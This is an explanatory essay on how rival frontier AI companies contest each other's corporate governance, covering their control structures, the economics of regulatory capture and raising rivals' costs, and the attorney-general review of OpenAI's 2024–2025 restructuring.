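# How rival AI developers contest each other's governance, and what this means for industry self-regulation

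## The companies, how they are governed, and who can challenge them

In December 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, asked California's attorney general to stop OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from becoming a for-profit company. Meta argued that startups could otherwise benefit from nonprofit status until they were about to turn a profit, according to Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024), which relayed a Wall Street Journal story. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, was already trying to block the conversion in court (CalMatters, 2025).

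Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Musk founded xAI, which has belonged to the rocket maker SpaceX since February 2026. These firms compete for customers, staff, computing power and investment. They also contest each other's governance, meaning who controls a company, what duties those people have, and which rules and checks apply to its models.

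Some of those rules come from law. Others are self-governance, meaning rules that companies set, check and enforce themselves, alone or jointly, without a legal duty to do so. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops in the company's offices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them access, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Such a promise lasts only as long as the people in control want to keep it, unless an outsider can hold them to it. Who is in control varies widely from company to company.

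### Who controls each company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it reorganised both. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the deal closed. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

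These powers may be weaker in practice than on paper, because the two boards consist mostly of the same people. A Foundation majority that removed the company's directors would largely be removing its own members. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practice across OpenAI. He attends the company's board as an observer without a vote, and OpenAI said that a second director would move to the same position within a year. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both.

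Campaigners at Not For Private Gain, who have scrutinised the restructuring, acknowledge in their *November update* that the Foundation has one hard power, which is to halt the release of a model. They add that only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but that others can also remove them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, but with a different governance arrangement. Its seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company in 2021. They worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion based on outstanding shares, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted (counting shares it may still have to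 issue), according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anyone can now buy Anthropic shares, but they carry almost no power. The publicly sold Class A shares have one vote each and together can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single Class F share carries the other 50.1%. It belongs to a "Founder LLC", a limited liability company made up of the seven co-founders, who decide by majority how to vote it. Together they own only about 10% of the company's value (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*). If they cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three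 founders for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's single Class T share, and its trustees elect four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing, describes the trust as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees. In October 2026 the trustees were the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty.

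The trust picks most of the board and the founders win almost every other shareholder vote, but it is less clear which of them prevails if they disagree. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees vote with them through their own special class of shares, and expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. On that reading, the trust is a firmer check on outside investors than on the founders. The company may have intended this, since the founders present themselves as stewards of its mission. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning to investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests.

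Few people can enforce the public benefit duty. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute limits suits over the balancing of interests to stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Customers and members of the public cannot sue on that ground. A rival could in principle buy enough stock to qualify, but judges can turn away a plaintiff who sues on a company's behalf while working against its interests.

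Google, Meta and SpaceX have no foundation or trust that picks directors. Their founders control them through shares with extra votes. At Alphabet, Google's parent, Class B shares carry ten votes each and hold 58.83% of the voting power, according to a 2026 share prospectus distributed by the investment bank Stifel. The co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of those shares. Mark Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes at Meta, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an undated shareholder proposal for the board to phase out the extra votes within about seven years. Such a proposal cannot pass without his votes.

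Musk has even tighter control of SpaceX. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, later renamed the unit SpaceXAI, and listed its own shares in June. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), Class B shares carry ten votes each and the right to elect a majority of the board, and Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* puts Musk's share of the votes at 85%. SpaceX and Anthropic both count as "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt a listed company from some governance requirements when one holder or group holds most of the votes.

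Microsoft has an ordinary governance structure, with one class of common stock, one vote per share, and no founder who controls the outcome of votes. It belongs in this group because it is OpenAI's largest outside shareholder of record, is a major seller of AI products, and controls an operating system and a cloud service that other developers use to reach customers.

| Company | Legal form and listing | Who picks the directors | Voting power of outside shareholders |
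|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, unlisted | OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit), all seats | None over appointments |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed November 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust, four of seven; Founder LLC decides the rest | At most 49.9% |
| Google (Alphabet) | Conventional company, listed | Holders of ten-vote shares, chiefly Page and Brin | About 41% |
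| Meta | Conventional company, listed | Zuckerberg | Under 39% |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Conventional company, listed June 2026 | Musk | About 15% |
| Microsoft | Conventional company, listed | Shareholders, one vote per share | All of it |

A competitor can usually challenge a company's management through its shareholders, by bidding for the shares or campaigning for investors to vote the directors out. At five of these six companies, neither route works without the consent of the people already in charge. Musk made an unsolicited bid for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, but Altman dismissed it as an attempt to "slow us down". A rival who wants to change how one of these companies operates therefore has to persuade someone outside it.

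### Rivals as investors, suppliers and customers

The same companies also have large financial ties to each other. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 reorganisation, and 24% by September 2026. Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026) reports that Microsoft keeps commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032. Microsoft's income from OpenAI has grown, reaching $10 billion in the quarter to the end of September, almost 11% of its total sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). This income combines payments for cloud computing with a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%. Neither company has confirmed that percentage, and Microsoft does not publish the split between the two sources.

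Anthropic has financial ties to more companies. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, held as Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia were among the buyers in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the listing. Much of the money returns to the same firms as payment for computing. Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion.

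Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and supplies it with cloud computing. It profits when Claude sells and also when a customer leaves Claude for Google's Gemini models, and it has no ordinary voting rights to influence Anthropic's decisions.

The oddest of these ties is between Anthropic and Musk. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for three years for capacity at Colossus, a data centre in Tennessee, as Semafor reported. That is $45 billion in total, or $15 billion a year, compared with the $12.7 billion that SpaceX's AI segment spent on capital investment in 2025, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Anthropic's payments can therefore help SpaceX fund its Grok models, which compete with Claude. When Musk publicly endorsed Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow frontier development,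 International Business Times noted that Anthropic was one of Musk's major customers. Outsiders cannot tell whether the contract and the endorsement are connected.

These ties limit which companies attack each other but do not prevent all attacks. Microsoft would damage a tenth of its own sales if it crippled OpenAI. Musk's companies have no such stake in OpenAI and have been suing it for years.

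### Where a complaint can go

Complaints about a rival go mainly to five kinds of body. They differ in what they can order and in who may ask.

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. They can demand documents, ask a court to block a transfer of charitable assets, or let a transaction proceed under binding conditions. Anyone can write to an attorney general without legal standing, as Meta did, but the attorney general alone decides whether to act. OpenAI's nonprofit origin therefore exposed it to a kind of challenge that Google and Meta do not face.

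Courts can award damages, order a company to do or stop doing something, and in some cases undo a transaction. A plaintiff has to show a legally recognised injury of its own and sue in time. Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, but a California jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, Asianet Newsable reports. People who buy shares in a listed company can normally sue over false statements in its prospectus. SpaceX has limited such suits with provisions that force some shareholder claims into private arbitration.

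The US competition agencies, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission, can investigate companies, sue to block mergers and seek orders ending conduct that shuts out competitors. Companies can also bring antitrust claims themselves. X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025, alleging that the two had together shut out rivals by building ChatGPT into Apple's devices. Apple has said the arrangement was not exclusive. In September 2026 the plaintiffs settled with Apple but kept their claims against OpenAI.

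Legislatures can impose new duties on every developer at once and back them with fines, and Congress can also override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. A company seeking a new law doesn't have to show that it was injured or that a rival did anything wrong, but it does need enough legislators to vote for the bill. Bills are therefore well suited to gaining an advantage by making competitors' business more expensive, which economists call raising rivals' costs. A single bill can do this and also create a safety rule that no developer can quietly drop.

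Voters elect public officials but cannot directly order a company to do anything, except in states such as California, where they can enact statutes by ballot initiative. California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general, so a company that fails to persuade one of them can spend money to influence who is elected next.

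## Why a company attacks a rival's governance and when rivals join forces

Each of these routes takes at least some legal spending and executives' time, and damages relations with the rival. Companies that do nothing also benefit. If Meta's letter had stopped OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, Google, Anthropic and xAI would have faced the same weakened competitor as Meta. Economists' studies of this kind of problem in oil, trucking and coal help to explain when a company will attack a rival and when it will wait for another company to do it.

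### What companies want from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries try to borrow the government's power to compel people, which companies lack. An industry may want cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes for its product, or official price-fixing. Stigler thought that industries usually prefer control over entry to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

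Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. This is close to what people now call regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, more than the public. Stigler never used that phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

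One of Stigler's examples involves a conflict between two industries, which makes it closer to the disputes between AI companies. By 1930 trucks carried an estimated 4% of American intercity freight, and railways were fighting them partly through state law. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Stigler compared truck weight limits across 48 states and found that they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, these factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states. However, heavy trucks damage poor roads, so some states might have limited them even without pressure from the railways.

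Voters rarely stop such rules. Each customer loses too little to make it worth finding out what happened, while the industry gains enough to pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions.

Later economists have softened Stigler's claim. A retrospective in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in his article, the first being that its most famous line is an overclaim. Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). US law requires drug makers to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large companies can bear the cost of doing so far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

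People who apply these ideas to AI disagree about how capture will affect the law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather rely on the general law of fraud, contract and injury than on new AI statutes. Some critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through safety laws. But the 17 AI policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits. That count depends on what the articles reported and does not measure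 how often the companies changed the outcome.

Both kinds of capture can occur in the same industry. A company that can comply cheaply may want a strict rule, while a competitor facing high compliance costs wants a weak one.

### Making a competitor more expensive to run

Stigler wrote mostly about whole industries. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, looked at how one firm can use regulation and other tactics against its competitors. They compared these tactics with predatory pricing, in which a company cuts its prices to drive a competitor out. A large predator loses money faster than its smaller victim and can only hope to recover the loss later. If it raises the rival's costs instead, the rival cuts its output, and the attacker can immediately raise prices or win customers, even if the rival stays in business. A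 mandatory product standard, for example, may exclude rivals at almost no cost to a company whose products already comply.

In their model, a dominant company competes with many small ones. If a measure makes each extra unit more expensive for the small companies to produce, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does, so it can profit from a measure that raises its own costs.

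A company gains little from such a measure if customers can easily do without the product or buy a substitute that the measure does not cover, because the price then hardly rises. For example, an American AI law would do little for the companies that backed it if their customers could switch to a foreign model that the law did not cover.

Fixed costs matter most to small companies and newcomers. Suppose a law required every developer to pay for a $10 million safety audit each year. The audit might be worth having, but it would cost a company with 100 million customers 10 cents per customer and a company with one million customers $10.

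An attack on a rival's governance raises the rival's costs less directly. A company that cannot change its legal form may have to offer investors better terms and may struggle to pay staff in shares. Delay, such as OpenAI's during its talks with the attorneys general, is also expensive because investors usually want compensation for uncertainty.

### When an attack pays

These ideas lead to a simple condition. A company gains from backing a measure against a rival if

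p × (d × R − C) > s

Here p is how much the company's effort raises the measure's chance of success, R is the rival's loss if the measure succeeds, and d is the share of that loss that the company captures. C is what the measure costs the company, and s is what the company spends on the effort. The part in brackets restates Salop and Scheffman's point that a company can accept higher costs of its own if it gains more than it loses.

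Suppose, for illustration, that a measure would cost the leading developer $2 billion. Its competitor A would pick up 30% of what the leader lost and its competitor B would pick up 15%, perhaps because more of the leader's customers see A as the natural alternative. Complying would cost A and B $100 million each, and a campaign would raise the measure's chance of success by ten percentage points.

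| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the leader's loss captured (d) | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Gain from the leader's loss (d × R) | $600 million | $300 million |
| Cost of the measure to itself (C) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Net gain if the measure succeeds | $500 million | $200 million |
| Expected gain when p = 0.1 | $50 million | $20 million |

A should therefore be willing to spend up to $50 million on the campaign, and B up to $20 million. A cheap method is worth using even if it has only a tiny chance of working. A letter to an official that raised the measure's chances by only a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $500,000 to A, far more than most letters cost to write.

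The leader will fight back. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) treats the contest over a rule as an auction in which companies bid through lobbying, litigation and campaign contributions. The target will spend up to the full amount it would lose under the rule to stop it. In the example, preventing the ten-point rise is worth $200 million to the leader, while A and B together can justify spending only $70 million. If officials sided with the highest bidder, the leader would win. But officials also have to apply the law and answer to voters, so the leader may be unable to undo the rise however much it spends. This is one reason to take a complaint to an attorney general or a court, where the leader's money counts for less than it does in lobbying.

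Newcomers are easier targets. A rule that keeps a start-up out of the market costs it little, because it was earning little, but saves the established companies from losing customers to it and having to lower their prices. In that case d can be greater than 1. Salop and colleagues concluded that a company gets more for its money by blocking potential entrants than by hurting established competitors, who have more to lose and will spend more to defend it.

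A company that owns part of its target also loses its ownership share of R, so it gains only if d is larger than that share. Microsoft owns 24% of OpenAI. If OpenAI lost $2 billion and Microsoft captured 15% of that, Microsoft would gain $300 million as a competitor but lose $480 million as a shareholder. Google owns roughly a tenth of Anthropic, so it would gain from an attack on Anthropic if d were above about 10%.

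Nobody outside a company can observe p or d, and the company itself can only guess at them. The condition also leaves out conviction and personal grievance, which motivate executives too and may lead them to spend far more than any expected profit would justify. It is still useful for comparing situations, because it shows which changes would make an attack more or less attractive.

### Why rivals gang up on the leader, and why they stop

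The largest company usually has the most to lose, and every competitor can hope to win some of it. In the example, A and B both gain from a measure against the leader, even though they compete with each other. If the target were a small developer with only $200 million at stake, and the measure still cost A and B $100 million each, A would capture $60 million and end up $40 million worse off. B would lose even more, so neither would pursue the measure.

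A and B may work toward the same outcome without an agreement. Musk and Meta both opposed OpenAI's conversion, Musk in court and Meta in its letter. But A and B will sometimes need to share the cost. If the campaign costs $60 million, neither would pay for it alone, since A expects to gain $50 million and B expects to gain $20 million. Together they expect to gain $70 million, so the campaign is worthwhile for both if B pays between $10 million and $20 million and A pays the rest.

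But each would prefer the other to pay. If the campaign costs only $40 million, A will run it even without help, and B can free-ride, collecting its expected $20 million without paying. B's best move is to praise the campaign and contribute as little as possible. If A also holds back, hoping B will pay, the measure may fail even though both wanted it. Stigler thought that industries with a few large firms could put more resources into campaigns for legislation, and frontier AI is such an industry. Free-riding may therefore be a smaller obstacle for AI developers than for farmers or truckers, but Salop and colleagues expected it to hold spending below what a measure is worth to its backers.

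A change of leader can break up the coalition. Suppose A overtakes the leader, and the measure places its heaviest duties on whichever developer is largest. A's cost might rise from $100 million to $700 million, while its gain from its rival's loss stayed at $600 million. A would then lose $100 million if the measure passed, and would have reason to oppose a measure it once paid to promote. B would have just as much reason to work with the former leader against A. A coalition can also end because it has won or lost. Companies that agree only that one rival should not complete one transaction have little reason to keep cooperating once the transaction closes or is blocked.

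*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) lists other changes that affect who wants a rule, including new technology, unexpected changes in costs, and new information about who benefits. For example, microwave, computer and satellite technology opened up businesses that regulation barred AT&T from entering, which made its protected telephone monopoly less valuable to the company. AI companies' technology and costs change much faster than AT&T's did, so their coalitions should be less stable.

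### Allies with better reasons

Rivals also find allies outside the industry. Yandle wrote his 1983 article while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, and had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for a White House council. He had expected to teach regulators how to avoid expensive mistakes, but found that some industry representatives feared losing the expensive rules.

Yandle explained this with a story about laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws close their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supply a moral argument that politicians can repeat in public, while the bootleggers supply money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he added that neither works well alone, and that bootleggers can rely on Baptists to see that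 officials enforce the rule.

The two groups differ on the details of regulation. Yandle noted that bootleggers would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want less competition, not less drinking. The 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required expensive scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, at every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did groups connected with high-sulphur coal from the eastern United States, since a power company that had to install scrubbers anyway had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west.

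The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison describes the coalitions fairly, since safety groups and AI companies do sometimes support the same bill. But the safety groups could still be right about the danger, just as the Baptists in Yandle's story could be right about alcohol.

One AI company can be both the Baptist and the bootlegger. Several founders of AI companies warned about dangerous AI before they had much to sell, and they now have a great deal to gain from rules based on those warnings. According to the abstract of *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by another economist with experience in several US administrations, the arguments that succeed vary dramatically from one administration to the next. A company that wants the same rule for years may therefore have good reason to change its moral argument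 for the rule when the administration changes.

### Three tests of sincerity

A company that sincerely fears a rival's conduct may behave exactly like one that wants the rival's customers. Both would write to the same attorney general, support the same bill and hire the same lawyers, and both might profit if they won. Salop and colleagues accepted that a single rule can correct a real market failure and also enrich the companies behind it, and they saw little conclusive evidence that profit-seeking alone explained environmental regulation or food and drug safety laws. Profit-seeking alone cannot explain a measure that could not plausibly raise rivals' costs. Most measures that AI companies support against each other could raise those costs, and for these, three questions help in judging the motive.

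**Does the measure burden its backer too?** A company that accepts a burden alongside its rivals is more believable than one that exempts itself. Yandle's warning signs include stricter standards for new producers than for existing ones, and "grandfather clauses", which exempt existing producers altogether. But accepting a burden does not prove sincerity. When US officials restricted logging in the early 1990s to protect the northern spotted owl, the timber company Weyerhaeuser limited logging on 320,000 acres of its own land. The restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Timber prices rose sharply, and the company's first-quarter profit in 1992 rose 81% to $86.6 million. A company clearly passes this test only if comparing C with d × R suggests that it is likely to lose overall.

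**Did the position survive a change of interest?** A company that demanded strict rules for the market leader, and still wants them after becoming the leader, has shown that it will hold its position against its own interests. Consistency is much weaker evidence if the company's interests have never changed. A change of position is also hard to interpret. Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed the Kyoto climate treaty, in June 1998. Friends of the Earth credited public pressure, while the chairman of one of Shell's parent companies talked about promoting gas in countries with large coal reserves, where Shell could expect to sell more gas. New evidence can also change an honest company's position, so the timing of the change and the company's stated reasons both matter.

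One test of whether a company's criticism of a rival is sincere is whether the company holds itself to the same standard. A developer that criticises a rival for releasing a model without outside testing, for example, should be letting outsiders test its own models. The test works only for rules that both companies could break. Meta accused OpenAI of planning to misuse charitable assets, but Meta was never a nonprofit, so its own conduct cannot show whether the accusation was sincere.

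The answers to the first and third questions can conflict. A company that already follows a safety practice by choice meets its own standard, but a law requiring the practice would cost it almost nothing and could cost its rivals a lot. This is the cheap product standard that Salop and Scheffman described. The fairest assessment includes what the company paid before the law existed, when its competitors were free to skip the practice. A company that adopted the practice a month before proposing the law deserves less credit than one that had paid for it for years.

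### What rivals know

Even a company that fails all three tests may be right about its rival, and a rival is often the party best able to make the complaint. Stigler's account of why the public stays ignorant is also a reason to value rivals. A customer who stands to lose $20 from a competitor's misconduct won't read its corporate filings, but Company A in the example can justify spending millions to do so. Its engineers know what careful testing involves and how long it takes. It can pay lawyers for years, and it may employ people who used to work for the company it accuses. The target has just as strong an incentive to expose weak claims, so officials who hear from both sides can learn more than they would from either alone.

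A company has little reason to expose a practice it shares with its rivals. If every developer rushes testing before releasing models, a company that complains about it invites a rule that will burden it as much as anyone else. Rivals will therefore tend to expose wrongs specific to one company, such as a breach of a charity's duties, and leave common ones to journalists, employees and researchers.

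Where the rival complains also matters. In court, each side can question the other's executives under oath and force it to hand over documents. A company that only writes a letter to an official usually faces neither.

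## Appeals to state attorneys general over OpenAI's restructuring

Meta sent its letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 12 December 2024. The letter's potential effect depended on Bonta's power over OpenAI, which came from charity law.

### Why two states had a say

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation whose articles of incorporation irrevocably dedicate its assets to the charitable purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue directors for selling its property too cheaply, so state law gives that job to the attorney general, an elected official. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware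 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general protects charitable assets under a separate statute, which also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

The most valuable asset of OpenAI's nonprofit was its control of the business. Investors in the for-profit subsidiary had capped returns, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board ran the whole enterprise. In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to move control to a new public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would get shares in exchange and run charitable programmes. Investors wanted the change, and the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in October 2024 would turn into debt if it did not restructure within two years, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit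 plan leaves many unanswered questions*.

The attorneys general had to decide whether a charity could give up control of a leading AI company, and for how much. California had faced something similar in the 1990s, when the health insurer Blue Cross of California moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted OpenAI to pay an independent charity in the same way. In October 2024 he estimated that control was worth at least $30 billion, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. OpenAI's lawyers later rejected comparisons with the health conversions, because those cases relied on a statute that covers only health facilities.

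### Meta's three arguments

Meta asked Bonta to block the conversion and examine how OpenAI had behaved as a nonprofit. Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too* quotes the letter's main complaint, that OpenAI was "taking and reappropriating assets it built as a charity" for private gain. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, replied that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive full value for its stake.

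Taylor's reply addressed the price but not the nonprofit's impending loss of control. OpenAI gave a longer answer in May 2025, in a letter to Bonta about other critics. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the nonprofit transferred assets to the subsidiary in 2019 in return for an equity stake, at a value set by an independent appraisal. The company also said that the nonprofit's charitable assets since then had mainly been its stakes in the business, and that nobody had diverted them. If that is right, it settles the complaint about 2019. It doesn't show what control was worth in 2024, which outsiders could not work out without OpenAI's accounts.

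Meta also warned that the restructuring would set a precedent for other start-ups to be "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable", giving their backers tax write-offs as well as the profits of ordinary investors. The tax point is weak because OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations, about 2% of what it took from investors in the October 2024 round alone. People who give to a nonprofit receive no shares in return, and those who bought stakes in the subsidiary were not making a donation. Meta's stronger objection was that OpenAI wanted to change its status and keep the benefits it had gained as a nonprofit. Some of those benefits, such as the trust of early staff, are hard to value.

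OpenAI answered the precedent argument by pointing to the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. That arrangement is widely accepted as proper. But the example supports keeping OpenAI's nonprofit in control, and in December 2024 OpenAI was planning to end that control.

Third, Meta argued that Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, should represent the public's interests in Musk's lawsuit. This was the least convincing of the three arguments because Musk owned a competitor. The day after Meta wrote, OpenAI also published material intended to show that he had once pushed for a for-profit OpenAI with himself in charge.

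In April 2025, Bonta's office refused Musk's request for "relator status", which lets a private person sue on the state's behalf. Tong reports in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office refused because Musk had not shown that this would benefit the public, and because he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. He had led a $97.4 billion bid for those assets two months earlier. His lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its nonprofit structure. The reply has some merit, since a rival bid can protect a charity from selling too cheaply. But a bidder wants a low price and the charity wants a high one, so the same person cannot easily represent both.

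All three arguments suited Meta, which planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, as OpenAI's lawyers noted. Blocking the conversion would have left OpenAI with billions of dollars of new debt and cost Meta nothing. A rule against converting charities would also have prevented future competitors from starting as charities and converting later. Supporting Musk cost Meta little, because he was paying for the lawsuit.

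### The other objectors and the change of plan

People who did not compete with OpenAI made many of the same points, often in more detail. On 9 April 2025, a group including LatinoProsperity and the California Teamsters petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring. The group accused OpenAI of failing to protect its charitable assets, according to Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*. It also wanted those assets properly valued and transferred to charities fully independent of OpenAI. Two days later, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's case, according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025).

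*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to both attorneys general, appeared on 23 April. More than 30 experts signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees, according to Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025). They argued that no amount of money would serve the charity's purpose as well as control of a leading AI company. They also objected that only shareholders could enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to its mission. One signatory, Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he was worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created" (*Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*, 2025).

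These objectors had less to gain than Meta, although some nonprofits might have hoped for grants from a new charity with tens of billions of dollars to give away.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI changed its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and own a large block of its shares. The business would still become a public benefit corporation. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the April petition rested on "misconceptions", since nobody was contemplating a conversion or an end to the nonprofit's control. But when the petitioners wrote, OpenAI was still arguing publicly that it needed to end that control to raise money, so the petition had accurately described a plan that OpenAI later dropped. The lawyers also admitted that many potential investors had stayed away because of the old structure, and that those who had invested had made their money conditional on changing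 it.

The new plan left open how the nonprofit would keep control. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Engadget that a majority of ordinary shares would secure control only for a while, because the company could issue more. A special class of shares with the right to elect directors would be more durable.

### What the states obtained

OpenAI chose the special shares, called Class N. California signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that Delaware would not object. The conditions appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in the Delaware announcement. The table compares these conditions with the safeguards the open letter's signatories wanted to preserve and with the petitioners' demand for a transfer of assets.

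| What the objectors wanted | What the states obtained |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the business | Yes. The Foundation alone appoints directors and can remove them, for as long as it keeps its Class N shares |
| The mission always outranks profit | Only on safety and security, where directors may consider nothing but the mission |
| Directors owe the public a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Yes for the Foundation's directors, but not for the company's directors as such |
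| A cap on investors' profits, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No cap |
| A board with a majority of independent directors | Yes, but the company's board decides who counts as independent |
| The nonprofit owns any AGI | No. The Foundation gets free use of the research, models and staff it reasonably needs |
| A promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | The company must publish the OpenAI Charter, which contains the promise, but no condition enforces it separately |
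| Transfer of the charitable assets to independent charities | No. The Foundation kept its stake |

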